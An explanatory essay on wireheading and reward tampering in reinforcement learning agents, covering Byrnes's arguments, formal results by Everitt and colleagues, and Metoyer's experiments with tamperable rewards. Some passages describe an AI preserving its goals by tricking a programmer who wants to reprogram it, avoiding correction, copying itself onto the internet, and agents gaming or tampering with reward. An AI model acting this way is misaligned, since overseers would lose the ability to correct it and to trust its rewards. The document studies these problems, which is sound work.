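The simple model used above to explain blocking can show how the video loses its appeal. The robot now predicts reward from two features: P, which is present whenever it sees a press, and S, which is present whenever it is looking at a screen. As before, the predicted reward is the sum of the weights of the features present. The learning rate is 0.5. Hundreds of real presses, each followed by a reward of 1, have brought the weight of P to 1. The robot has never seen a press on a screen, so the weight of S is 0.

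The robot then plays the recording. It predicts 1 + 0 = 1 and receives a reward of 0, so the error is −1. P falls to 0.5 and S falls to −0.5. They now add up to 0, so the robot predicts no reward from a second video.

The first video has also halved the real button's value, because the rule attributes the error equally to both features. Real presses restore that value. The table shows what happens if real presses and videos then alternate.

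| Event | Predicted reward | Received reward | Error | P afterwards | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First video | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Real press | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Video | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.625 | −0.625 |
| Real press | 0.625 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.813 | −0.625 |
| Video | 0.188 | 0 | −0.188 | 0.719 | −0.719 |
| After many of each | 1 for a press, 0 for a video | The same | 0 | 1 | −1 |

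The video becomes slightly tempting again after each real press, because P has recovered and S has not yet fallen far enough to cancel it. The temptation shrinks each time until P is 1 and S is −1, the only pair of weights that predicts both events correctly.

This arithmetic is an illustration. A real robot would have thousands of features, a much lower learning rate, and a value function that is not a simple sum. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the rule in 1972 to explain how animals learn from signals, including two effects that resemble the robot's experience.

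Extinction and conditioned inhibition are two ways an animal can learn to respond less to a food signal. In extinction, the signal stops being followed by food. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal for food, and salivated less and less once the signal came without food. In conditioned inhibition, a light brings food on its own but never when a tone accompanies it, so the animal learns that the tone cancels the light. The tone then weakens the animal's response to other food signals too. For the robot, the screen works like the tone.

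Animals also depart from the rule. An extinguished response often comes back after a rest or in a different place, which suggests that the animal has learned when the signal fails rather than simply forgotten it. A robot that learned similarly might give up on the video in the living room but try it again in the kitchen.

The model also makes wrong predictions if the screen sometimes shows cartoons. With S at −1, the robot predicts −1 from a cartoon and receives 0. The error of +1 raises S to −0.5, so the robot expects 0.5 from the next video of a press. No pair of weights predicts all three rewards correctly, because real presses require P = 1, cartoons require S = 0, and videos of presses require P + S = 0. Rats mostly avoid this problem, since hearing the tone on its own does not usually make them unlearn what it means. The robot can avoid it with a third feature that is present only when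 a press appears on a screen and has a weight of −1, leaving P at 1 and S at 0. Neural networks can learn combined features like this one.

### Why the robot might watch a few more times

The picture appears before the reward fails to arrive, which gives the video a brief advantage. The two-feature model omits this because it treats the picture and the missing reward as a single event.

The temporal-difference error described at the start, r + γV(s') − V(s), shows the effect. Suppose again that γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, with one value for each situation. The robot is holding a remote control, a situation with a value of 0. It presses play and sees the button being pressed on the screen. This picture starts with a value of 1 because it resembles a real press. Then the video ends and no reward comes.

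| Viewing | Error when the picture appears | V(holding the remote) afterwards | Error when no reward comes | V(picture) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.23 | 0.34 | −0.25 | 0.13 |
| 4 | −0.23 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |

The first time the picture appears, it raises the robot's expectation of reward, so the robot becomes more inclined to pick up the remote even though the video has just failed to deliver that reward. This inclination doesn't begin to weaken until the third viewing. A robot with no better option might well watch several times, so the commenter's description of a dim agent is fairly accurate for the first few minutes.

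How long this lasts depends on how quickly the agent learns. Byrnes accepts that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, needs its reward function to trigger millions of times before it gets very good at Go, but he does not think all reinforcement learning has this limit. A person who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can plan a return visit, including booking a table and taking the bus. Byrnes uses this example to argue that a few presses would be enough to make a brain-like AI want its reward button. An AI that learned that fast should also need only a few videos to find out that they bring no reward.

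### When learning is switched off

A robot with frozen weights never learns that the video brings no reward. Suppose that tidying the room takes five steps and then brings a button press, while playing the video takes one step. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a robot that has never seen a video scores tidying at 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and the video at 0.9. It chooses the video and gets no reward, but its weights don't change, so it makes the same choice every time.

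Under the two-feature rule with a learning rate of 0.5, a learning robot makes this mistake once. With a more realistic rate of 0.01, it plays the video 36 times in a row before tidying gets the higher score. Learning is therefore not enough if it is very slow and the imitation is much easier to get than the real thing.

Freezing does less harm if the developers included recordings in training, because the robot's value function would already give them a low score. The value function could still score an imitation too highly if the developers hadn't anticipated it, such as a toy button with a realistic click. A frozen network with a memory might also adapt if it received its past rewards as input, as in gwern's lever game, but the tidying robot's network doesn't receive them.

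A learning agent corrects its mistake only after making it. Byrnes gives the example of an AI with a fitness goal that forces its user to do cardio forever on pain of death. If this keeps bringing reward, the AI is gaming its specification and will carry on. If the reward does not come, the value function updates and the AI releases the user, but only after holding them captive. *Reward button alignment* gives two cases in which the value function's first judgement of a new plan matters a great deal. One is irreversible actions, such as an AI modifying itself. The other is actions that the agent deliberately avoids, because it never gets the feedback that would change its mind. The video is a favourable case for Byrnes's argument because trying it wastes only a minute and does no harm.

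### When the agent cannot tell the difference

Suppose the robot has no feature for screens, so that a press and a recording of a press look identical to it and P is the only weight left. With a learning rate of 0.5, each video halves P and each real press moves it halfway to 1. If the two alternate, P ends up alternating between one third and two thirds. If the robot sees only videos, P falls towards 0 and the robot stops valuing its button. The video does not satisfy this robot either, and it also lowers the value the robot gives to a real press.

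Byrnes's own proposal makes it harder to tell a real press from a recording. *Reward button alignment* suggests giving the AI a video feed of the person pressing the button, so that it reliably sees something just before each reward. Because this AI sees every real press on a screen, it needs some other way to tell a live feed from a recording, such as a clock in the picture. It could also use its memory of starting the video, which would be hard to miss.

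A capable agent would probably look for such clues. Cohen argues, in a forum discussion of how AI systems generalise, that sufficiently advanced agents will probably have to test competing models of which events lead to reinforcement, or they would fail at some tasks. "The sight of a press brings reward" and "a press brings reward" are two such models, and a single video is enough to tell them apart.

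The commenter was therefore partly right about intelligence, since an agent must be able to represent the difference between a button press and a recording of one before it can learn to value only the press. But that ability is not enough, because a frozen robot could have a good concept of a recording in its world model and still have a value function that scores any picture of a press highly.

Designers can also keep the agent from ever seeing the button pressed, so that a video of a press has no value to it. In Byrnes's example, an AI sends an email, and its developers pause it while they read the email and decide on a score. When they restart it, it receives the reward immediately. Byrnes expects the AI to find sending a good email satisfying, much as a hungry person finds swallowing food satisfying. He still thinks the plan is bad, because he expects such an AI to try to copy itself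 onto the internet and gain power there.

### When the reward comes from the picture

So far the reward has depended on the button, and showing an image of the button does not put a 1 in the register. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to reward. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. The robot can play the video, but what the screen shows does not affect the register, so playing the video is not an instrumental goal, however capable the robot becomes.

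The test concerns what would actually bring reward, so a robot with a mistaken value function might still play the video for a while. If no causal path runs from an action to the reward, the agent has no instrumental goal of taking that action, but the existence of a path doesn't guarantee such a goal.

A video of the button can affect the reward register if a program replaces the button and wire, monitoring the room through a camera and giving a reward of 1 whenever it detects a hand pressing a button. When the robot holds the video up to the camera, it predicts a reward of 1 and receives 1. The prediction error is 0, so learning no longer lowers the video's value as it did before. If the person sometimes overlooks a tidy room and doesn't press the button, the robot will learn to value the video above tidying.

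Holding a video of the button up to the camera is input tampering, and the robot may understand completely what it is doing. Someone who knows that a diet drink contains no sugar can still enjoy its sweetness, since the pleasure starts with a signal from the tongue. The video would be a crude delusion box. Everitt and colleagues note that reward tampering is clearest in online learning, where the agent acts in the same environment that produces its rewards. If the robot had finished its training elsewhere and no longer learned, the video would not reinforce its behavior.

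The robotic gripper that Africa and Ting describe shows that a camera can mislead a reward function in practice. The reward function was trained on the choices of people who watched short clips of the gripper's attempts and picked the better ones. The gripper fooled them by appearing to grasp. Further training this way could only make it better at looking successful. Its developers dealt with the problem by adding thick lines to the scene, which helped the judges see depth.

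Language models can exploit a learned reward without any camera. Developers often train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the language model to score highly on it. They usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour. Byrnes, writing from memory in a comment on his reply to Silver and Sutton, says that if they remove the penalty and train hard, the language model finds high-reward text unlike anything the reward model has seen, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over. The reward model is intact and scores the language model's actual output, so this is specification gaming and not input tampering. As with the video, though, the imitation does produce a high reward, so the agent has no reason to give it up.

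### Receiving, feeling and knowing

Byrnes replies that the agent gets no reward after the video, does not feel rewarded, and recognises that the video is not the real thing. These three claims are easy to confuse.

Whether the agent gets a reward depends on the equipment, regardless of the agent's intelligence. Anyone can check whether it got one by reading the register.

Byrnes's explanation of why the agent stops watching does not depend on whether the agent feels anything. The learning rule requires only a negative prediction error, and the calculations above could be done in a spreadsheet. Byrnes may still mean the word "feel" literally, since he thinks a brain-like AI would have a fairly clear claim to consciousness.

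Whether an agent knows the difference between the button and a video of it depends on its world model. A robot can learn to ignore videos just by putting a negative weight on screens, without knowing what a recording is. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about the opposite behaviour, reward tampering. They leave open whether an agent would need advanced causal reasoning to tamper with its reward, and cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that competence often comes before comprehension. Conversely, a robot that holds a video up to its reward camera can know exactly what a recording is and still use one.

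The jazz listener fits the claim about reward better than the claim about knowledge. Her music is real, and it is the same music she has always liked, but she loses interest because it no longer brings reward. Similarly, if the wire behind the wall corroded through, the robot's own button would stop producing reward, and the robot would learn to ignore the button as it ignored the video.

For a learning agent, the "real thing" is whatever reliably brings reward, which need not be the button its designers installed. Discussing *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes asks what would happen if the AI built its own button and wired it correctly to its own reward channel. Pressing that button would bring reward. Byrnes says the AI might or might not try this. He says the defence would be security that keeps the AI away from its source code and reward channel, but he does not expect that security to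 hold against a superintelligence.

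## Whether an agent that understands the wire would short-circuit it

The commenter who thought that only a dull agent would enjoy the video had a larger objection. They argued that as an agent becomes more intelligent, its interest moves closer to the reward, from the picture to the button and, since nothing stops it there, to the wire.

People care about things other than their own reward circuits, and the commenter credits evolution for this. Within a lifetime, a learner has only its own experience to draw on and cannot learn where any mistake is fatal, but evolution can learn from deaths. It did most of the learning in advance and left people caring about reality in particular ways, and culture added more. On this view, an agent left to its own reward learning would end up wireheading, so designers should let some process outside the agent work out what is worth caring about, then pass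 the result on through the agent's design or through imitation.

Byrnes replies that evolution did part of this work through reward. Falling off a cliff often kills, so people evolved a fear of heights, and through that fear each person learns to keep away from edges. His main disagreement is over whether understanding the wire would make an agent want it.

### Knowing about the wire and wanting it

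His argument has three premises:

1. An agent judges a plan with its value function as it stands when the agent considers the plan.
2. Finding out that a wire would pay updates the world model and leaves the value function alone.
3. The value function changes when a reward differs from the prediction, so the agent has to try the wire before the wire's payoff can change what it wants.

These premises explain why the red-button agent need not want to short the wire. Byrnes assumes that the agent understands wiring well; it keeps a drawer of similar buttons in the basement and wires them up for its own projects. It would see a short as a loss, because the short would wreck the button and make the agent stop caring about it.

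The argument depends mostly on the premise that gaining knowledge does not change the value function. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes separates two learning processes in a brain-like agent, one that learns how the world works and one that learns what to want. For example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda teaches someone a fact without giving them a new desire, while trying a new activity and enjoying it does give them one.

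Byrnes gives the example of cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. People become addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading neuroscience papers about it. His actions depend on how much he wants the drug rather than on how much reward he predicts from it.

An agent can also know where its motives came from, and what its makers intended, without wanting what they intended. *The technical alignment problem*, an instalment of Byrnes's series on brain-like AI, borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander. Aliens arrive, prove that they created humanity, and explain that they had meant people to eat their own children. People would understand this intention but would refuse the aliens' offer to insert the missing gene.

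The commenter and Byrnes both start from the fact that they don't want cocaine. The commenter concludes that learning from reward within a lifetime can't fully explain human motives, while Byrnes concludes that such learning doesn't make people want whatever would reward them most. Addiction supports Byrnes's conclusion. Cocaine strongly affects the people who take it, so evolution has not made their reward systems immune to it, and everyone else is protected at least partly because they haven't tried it. But most people who refuse cocaine have also heard what it does to its users, so the example can't show how much of their reluctance comes from a value function that cocaine has never changed and how much from other people's warnings, which the robot may not have.

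### One accident with the wire

Byrnes does not conclude that the wire is harmless. He calls wireheading an attractor, meaning a state that is hard for an agent to leave.

In the additive model from the earlier sections, one accident is enough to attract the robot to the signal in the wire. The sight of a press starts with a weight of 1, and the signal starts with a weight of 0 because blocking kept the credit with the press. The learning rate is 0.5. While hanging a shelf, the robot drills into the wall and the bit bridges the wire, sending a signal without a press. The robot predicted a reward of 0 and receives 1, so the signal's weight rises to 0.5.

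Suppose that tidying takes five steps and ends in one press, which also sends one signal. A battery on the wire would send a signal at every step, so five in the same time. Ignoring discounting and the time it takes to connect the battery, the robot scores five steps of tidying at 1 and five steps of battery at 0 before the accident. Afterwards, each signal adds 0.5, so it scores tidying at 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the battery at 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The robot now prefers the battery, although its knowledge of batteries has not changed.

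Rewards earned by tidying correct little of this. At the next press the robot predicts 1.5 and receives 1, so the weights fall to 0.75 for the press and 0.25 for the signal. Together they predict the reward from every later press exactly, so they stop changing. The robot still values using the battery at 1.25 and tidying at 1.

Accidents are more likely if the robot explores. Many reinforcement learning algorithms occasionally take a random action so the agent can discover new things. Suppose the robot acts at random on 1% of its steps, and one random action in a thousand would bridge an exposed wire. It will short the wire once in 100,000 steps on average, or about every 28 hours at one step a second. A wire inside a closed wall is much safer, because the robot would have to hit on a long, specific sequence of actions by chance.

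### How videos can make the wire valuable

An agent does not always have to try the wire before wanting it. The robot can also come to value the signal by comparing real presses with videos, without ever touching the wall.

Suppose the robot has read the wiring diagram, so it knows that a real press sends a signal and a video of one does not, and suppose it notices no other difference between them. The press starts with a weight of 1 and the signal with 0. After the first video, which brings no reward, the weight of the press falls to 0.5. At the next real press the robot predicts 0.5 and receives 1, and the two features share the correction equally, which raises the press to 0.75 and the signal to 0.25. Each further round of one video and one press reduces the weight of the press by a quarter of its current value. The press approaches 0 and the signal approaches 1, the only pair of weights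 that predicts both events correctly, so the value moves from the button to the wire, as the commenter feared.

The result changes if the robot also notices that the video is on a screen. Correct predictions now require

press + signal = 1

press + screen = 0

Many sets of weights satisfy these equations, but the learning rule reaches only one. If real presses add a total of a to the signal's weight and videos add a total of b to the screen's weight, the press gains both amounts, so its final weight is 1 + a + b. Substituting gives 1 + 2a + b = 1 and 1 + a + 2b = 0, so a = 1/3 and b = −2/3. The final weights are 2/3 for the press, 1/3 for the signal and −2/3 for the screen.

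The same algebra applies to a robot that notices n separate clues that a video is playing, such as the screen, the missing click and its own memory of pressing play. The signal's final weight is 1 / (2n + 1). The last column below compares five steps of battery with five steps of tidying, which always scores 1 once the weights have settled.

| What the robot notices | Final weight of the press | Final weight of the signal | Score of the battery |
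|---|---|---|---|
| Only that videos send no signal | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Also the screen | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 |
| Also the screen and the missing click | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Also the screen, the missing click and pressing play | 6/7 | 1/7 | 0.71 |
| It learned to discount videos before it learned about the signal | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that notices only the screen would still choose the battery, although it has never tried one, but three clues are enough to keep it tidying. The comparison depends on how long tidying takes, because the battery gives reward at every step. If tidying took fifty steps, a weight of just over 1/50 on the signal would be enough for the robot to choose the battery.

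More intelligence can therefore help or harm. A robot has to be fairly clever to give the wire any credit, but the more it notices about a video, the less credit is left for the wire. The order of learning matters even more, since blocking leaves the signal with no weight in the last row.

Turner has suggested that an agent whose values form around making diamonds, and which learns only later how its training works, might barely be motivated by reward. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, disagrees, though with low confidence. He argues that a large neural network may faintly contain all the competing explanations of reward from the start, in which case the order of the evidence would matter little. He expects this to apply more to language models than to reinforcement learning. He adds that an accurate model of whatever produces the reward always predicts the reward at least as well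 as any rival, so no feedback can count against it. Turner answers that reinforcement learning strengthens the thinking behind rewarded actions and does not select for the best prediction of reward.

### Judging the future by present standards

The idea that an agent scores plans by its current values has a formal counterpart in the observation-utility agent, which Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* contrasts with a standard reinforcement learning agent. The standard agent chooses by predicted reward, as in the classical argument. The observation-utility agent assesses future plans with its current utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes.

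The standard agent predicts what score its scoring rule will output, and will tamper with the rule if that produces a higher score. The observation-utility agent instead uses its current rule to score the future it predicts. If that rule is "score 1 when a person finds the room tidy and presses the button", a future with a battery on the wire and socks on the floor scores 0. In the earlier calculation over 100 steps, interfering scored 90 and tidying scored 60. Under this rule, interfering would score 0 and tidying would still score 60.

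Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, because redesigning the agent removes the incentive. The hard problem arises when nobody can build the rule into the agent. If the aim is to satisfy a person, the person's judgement is outside the agent, and the agent may find it easiest to manipulate the person into being satisfied.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) had already proposed a way to cope with not knowing the right rule. It describes value learners, which maximise a utility function that they don't know at first. The designers specify what counts as evidence about that function, and the agent scores possible futures by its current best understanding of the evidence. Dewey objects that ordinary reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Turner thinks this is wrong about trained agents, and Demski agrees that a definition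 does not explain why an agent would wirehead.

Tomasik (2014) suggests, while calling the argument speculative, that the answer depends on whether an agent scores an action with its current utility function or the one it will have afterwards. An agent that uses the later function can rewrite it to give the action the highest possible score. An agent that uses its current function foresees that the rewrite would stop it from working towards what it now wants, so it rejects the rewrite and takes care not to make one by mistake. It could still do so, because it may not realise that a change to its own program will corrupt its goals.

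Byrnes illustrates this in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* with someone who loves the moon. If a supervillain threatened to blow it up, that person would not choose to believe that the moon was a paper circle taped to the ceiling. A reader objected that people adopt comforting false beliefs all the time. They do, but seldom on purpose. Tomasik notes that people can't choose a belief at will, though they may stumble on a comforting one and hold on to it. That is closer to the accident with the drill than to deliberately shorting the wire.

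### Three ways to score a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove versions of these claims for idealised agents that can rewrite themselves at any step. In the paper's example, a chess program types its moves into a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the program types the command depends on which utility function it uses to score later events and which version of itself it expects to be choosing its actions.

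| Type of agent | Scores later events with | Expects later choices to come from | What it does with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either version | Rewrites its utility function to return 1 |
| Ignorant | The utility function it has now | Its present self | Has no preference, and may harm itself by accident |
| Realistic | The utility function it has now | Its rewritten self | Leaves its utility function alone |

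The hedonistic agent reaches the highest total any agent could have, 1 / (1 − γ), whatever happens on the board. The ignorant agent predicts the future as if its present self would make every later move, so its forecasts never account for a rewrite. The realistic agent foresees that a player satisfied with any move will lose, which is bad by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version of the realistic agent will also act optimally by the original utility function, even though the agent can rewrite itself.

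The proof covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that goes into it, so the realistic chess program might still alter the chessboard software to report wins. The tidying robot has the same problem if it is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which in this framework means that its utility function returns the latest reward. It would refuse to rewrite that function but would still short the wire, because connecting a battery raises the reward. Its current utility function would give it a reason not to bypass the button only if that function measured something about the button or the room instead.

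### When someone changes the reward function

The 2021 paper on reward tampering calls the same principle current-reward-function optimisation, and traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the change beneficial. Write R_k for the reward function the agent has at step k. A standard agent choosing at step k maximises

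R_{k+1}(next state) + R_{k+2}(the state after that) + ...

so it gains if it can make the later reward functions more generous. A current-reward-function agent maximises

R_k(next state) + R_k(the state after that) + ...

and a generous function later on adds nothing to this sum. It also needs some policy for what happens if the reward function changes anyway, because from then on it will pursue something else and may undo its own earlier work.

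Everitt and colleagues compare the possibilities in a small grid world where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. A user standing on the grid corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1.

| Agent | What it does about the reward function | What it collects |
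|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning agent | Sets both payments to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current-reward-function agent that plans for future changes | Avoids the user and the switches | Rocks |
| Current-reward-function agent that ignores future changes | Neither avoids the user nor touches the switches | Diamonds, after the user's correction |

The agent that plans for changes to its reward function protects that function, including the mistake in it. The agent that ignores them chooses each action as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest the first design where accidental damage is the main worry and the second where people need to be able to change the agent's goals. They cite analyses in which some common learning algorithms might behave in one of these ways without being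 designed to. Variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may plan for changes, while Q-learning, which assumes the agent takes the best action next, may ignore them.

These results also depend on conditions that can fail outside a gridworld. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's choices. If others could inspect the reward function, the agent might alter it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. Rewards must depend on the state of the world and not on the contents of the reward function at the time. For the agent that plans for changes, the reward function must also reveal nothing about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it to learn from the user's reaction.

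Byrnes considers his brain-like agent similar to the observation-utility design. Its value function serves as the utility function, and the reward signal occasionally revises it from outside. Shorting the wire would let a corrupted signal make those revisions. Demski accepts the comparison but expects the result to be messy, because it is hard to give such an agent evidence that would rule out the wireheading interpretation of its goal. Cohen and colleagues found the same ambiguity.

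### Too much learning and too little

A brain-like agent starts with a more or less random value function, so reward has to correct it before it is useful. But each correction also brings the value function closer to the reward that plans would really bring. If the two matched perfectly, the agent would value connecting a battery to the wire at exactly the reward it would get, and it would wirehead. Byrnes therefore wants value to converge toward reward, but not perfectly, and he has no method for stopping at the right point.

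He divides the alignment problem into two parts. An agent is outer-aligned if its reward signal is high when the agent does what its designers intended, and inner-aligned if its value function agrees with the reward a plan will lead to. With a wire in reach, a perfectly inner-aligned robot values the battery. A robot that values button presses and ignores the wire stays away from the wall because it is inner-misaligned.

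*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a dilemma over how much to shape an agent's desires. An agent shaped too much exploits every flaw in its reward function, including an unguarded wire. If it is shaped too little, its desires depend on accidents of what it learned first, and are unclear about things it had no concept of when the shaping stopped. For example, a robot that stopped learning after a year of tidying bedrooms might put away a half-assembled engine that a mechanic had laid out on a workshop floor.

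The obvious remedy is to stop the agent from learning new desires after a set time while letting it continue to learn facts. Byrnes thinks this is too crude and prefers to block only certain updates in certain situations. He believes human compassion works somewhat like this. In his view, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when they are present, and it keeps applying what it learned when they are absent without unlearning it. One reader pointed out that an agent could easily learn desires both too much and too little at once, so describing these as opposite problems wrongly suggests a safe middle. For example, the robot with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 has learned enough about the signal to want a battery but still does not know what its owner wanted the button for.

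### Agents that protect what they want

So far the robot has mostly been indifferent to the wire, but one that foresees how the wire would change its desires has a reason to avoid it. Hibbard explains his refusal to become a methamphetamine addict this way. His model of the world predicts that the drug would make him stop valuing his health and the people close to him, which is a bad result by his present motives. This is a stronger protection than Byrnes's lack of interest in cocaine, because an indifferent robot might still bridge the wire by accident while hanging a shelf, whereas one that wants to avoid the change will check where the wire runs before it drills.

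Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want the cravings that would follow. He calls the general habit deliberate incomplete exploration, in which an agent keeps away from situations that would reward it strongly because it doesn't want the desires they would create. An AI could also edit its own program to slow the changes in its desires, which people can't easily do to their brains.

Preserving its goals helps an agent achieve almost any goal that concerns the future, whether or not a wire is involved. *The technical alignment problem* describes a hypothetical AI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer opening a laptop to reprogram it. The AI's value function gives a low score to the thought "I will let this happen" because it leads to a future in which cancer is less likely to be cured, so the AI drops it. The thought "I will trick the programmer into leaving me alone" leads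 to a better future by the same measure, so the AI keeps it and starts planning.

Continued learning makes the problem worse, because what the agent learns could change the goals it already has. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out conditions under which an agent that is still learning its values has reason to interfere with that learning, and constructs an "indifferent" agent that does not. The 2016 paper on self-modification warns that a realistic agent might modify itself to stop learning values or to stop exploring, because both can lead to outcomes that are worse by its current values.

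Byrnes considers the motive to preserve one's current desires a very strong default but not inevitable, and he draws on human examples. Someone leading a years-long nuclear disarmament project would refuse a drug that made them perfectly content with the world as it is. But many people are glad that their desires have changed over the decades, and call it growing wiser. An AI could likewise have some desires that lead it to accept certain changes in its others.

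The motive to preserve its current goals keeps a robot that already wants tidy rooms away from the wire, so designers should welcome it in that case. If the motive appears while the robot wants button presses for their own sake, it leads the robot to avoid the people who would correct it.

An agent that wants to keep its current desires may tamper with its reward signal. Suppose the person decides that pressing the button was a poor way to reward the robot and disconnects it. The next press the robot sees would bring 0 where it predicted 1, and the weight it gives to presses would halve with each press. To keep valuing presses, the robot could write a 1 into its reward register whenever it saw a press. The prediction error would then be 0, and its desires would not change. This would be wireheading, because the reward signal would no longer track anything the person wanted, even though the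 robot had no interest in the reward.

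## What experiments with tamperable rewards have found

Several researchers have trained agents that can interfere with their own reward. Metoyer ran the most detailed of these experiments and fixed the predictions for each round before running the tests. The agents move around small grids of rooms and learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The reward for reaching the goal is 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the steps used, so a quick success gives almost 1.

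A beginner seldom reaches the goal by luck, so designers often add a second reward for progress along the way. Metoyer modelled this one on hunger and calls it a satiation reward. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step, and the matching event lowers it. The squares of the three needs add up to the drive, and the agent's reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

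drive = explore² + grasp² + open²

reward = drive before the step − drive after the step

At the start, the drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Metoyer then let the agent tamper by making one of its seven actions, which otherwise does nothing, set all three needs to 0. Using this action on the first step immediately gives a reward of 0.75, without a key or an open door.

The reset can't keep giving this much reward. Suppose the needs grow by 1/160 per step, and the agent presses the reset, waits 16 steps and presses again. Each need has risen to 0.1, so the drive has risen to 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. The agent lost 0.03 in reward while the drive was rising, and the second press returns that amount. Over an episode, the total satiation reward is the starting drive minus the final drive. The drive can't go below 0, so the total can't exceed 0.75. Some researchers favour such capped rewards because they give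 an agent little reason to go to extremes.

The cap did not protect performance on the task. Metoyer trained 20 agents from different random starts in each of four settings, with and without the reset. The settings paired each of two growth rates for the needs with or without normalisation, a common PPO option that rescales the learning signal within each small batch of experience. An agent counted as solving the task if it succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training.

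| Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total | | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |

In a second task, where the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a ball, all 20 agents without the reset succeeded and none with it did. The reset also made the satiation reward worse than having no satiation reward. With normalisation on, 11 of 20 agents solved DoorKey on the task reward alone, compared with 1 of 20 with the slower-growing needs and the reset.

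### What the best policy would do

An agent that never reaches the goal returns at most 0.75. A typical shortest solution takes 17 steps and gets about 0.98 from the task reward, before any satiation reward. To check that solving the task is the better choice, Metoyer replayed solutions on 200 room layouts. On every layout in the settings with a reset, the best solution returned at least 1.46. The trained agents returned about 0.7, collecting 93% to 96% of the satiation cap and almost nothing from the task.

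The best solutions used the reset once or twice. Pressing it at the start brings forward reward that the agent would otherwise collect in pieces, and it keeps the needs low on the way to the goal. The gain over never pressing it was only 0.012 to 0.048 in a simplified version of the grid. A perfect reward maximiser would therefore tamper briefly and then open the door. The trained agents did badly even by the reward they were receiving, so the problem was in how they learned.

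This result is limited because the calculation assumes an agent that sees the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. But agents with the same view solved the task when they had no reset.

Metoyer suggests an untested explanation. An untrained agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and already earns most of the cap. The frequent small rewards then teach it little except when to press, and they may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Nearly all the agents reached the goal early in training, typically first doing so after about 27,000 of two million steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had ever partly learned the task.

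The agents' final choices were close to random and don't look like a craving for the reset. With the slower-growing needs, they pressed on 6% to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected by chance. With faster growth, they pressed on 19% to 27%. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task and adjusted its press rate to how fast the needs grew.

### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a fixed cost from the training reward for each press, using the slower growth rate with normalisation on.

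| Cost per press | Solved | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer expected PPO to keep pressing even at a penalty of 0.1, and predicted that 17 agents would tamper and 3 would solve the task. Only 7 pressed at least once per episode, and all 20 solved the task. They learned more slowly than agents that had never had a reset.

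The penalty worked because Metoyer controlled it and applied it separately from the needs that the agent could reset, so no action by the agent could avoid it. A tidying robot with a battery on its reward wire would need a penalty delivered through a channel that the battery didn't affect.

### Farming the key

Some agents exploited the satiation reward without touching the reset. They repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. Metoyer calls this farming and distinguishes it from tampering. Farming is specification gaming, because the pick-ups are real and the reward function counts them correctly.

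Farming, like tampering, didn't benefit the agent. The agent kept one need low while the other two rose almost to 1, so the drive climbed from 0.75 to more than 2, and the agent lost between 1.27 and 1.54 over an episode. In DoorKey, agents farmed when the needs grew quickly. None did at a rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The farming disappeared when Metoyer turned normalisation off. In the second task, agents repeated pick-ups early in training and then stopped.

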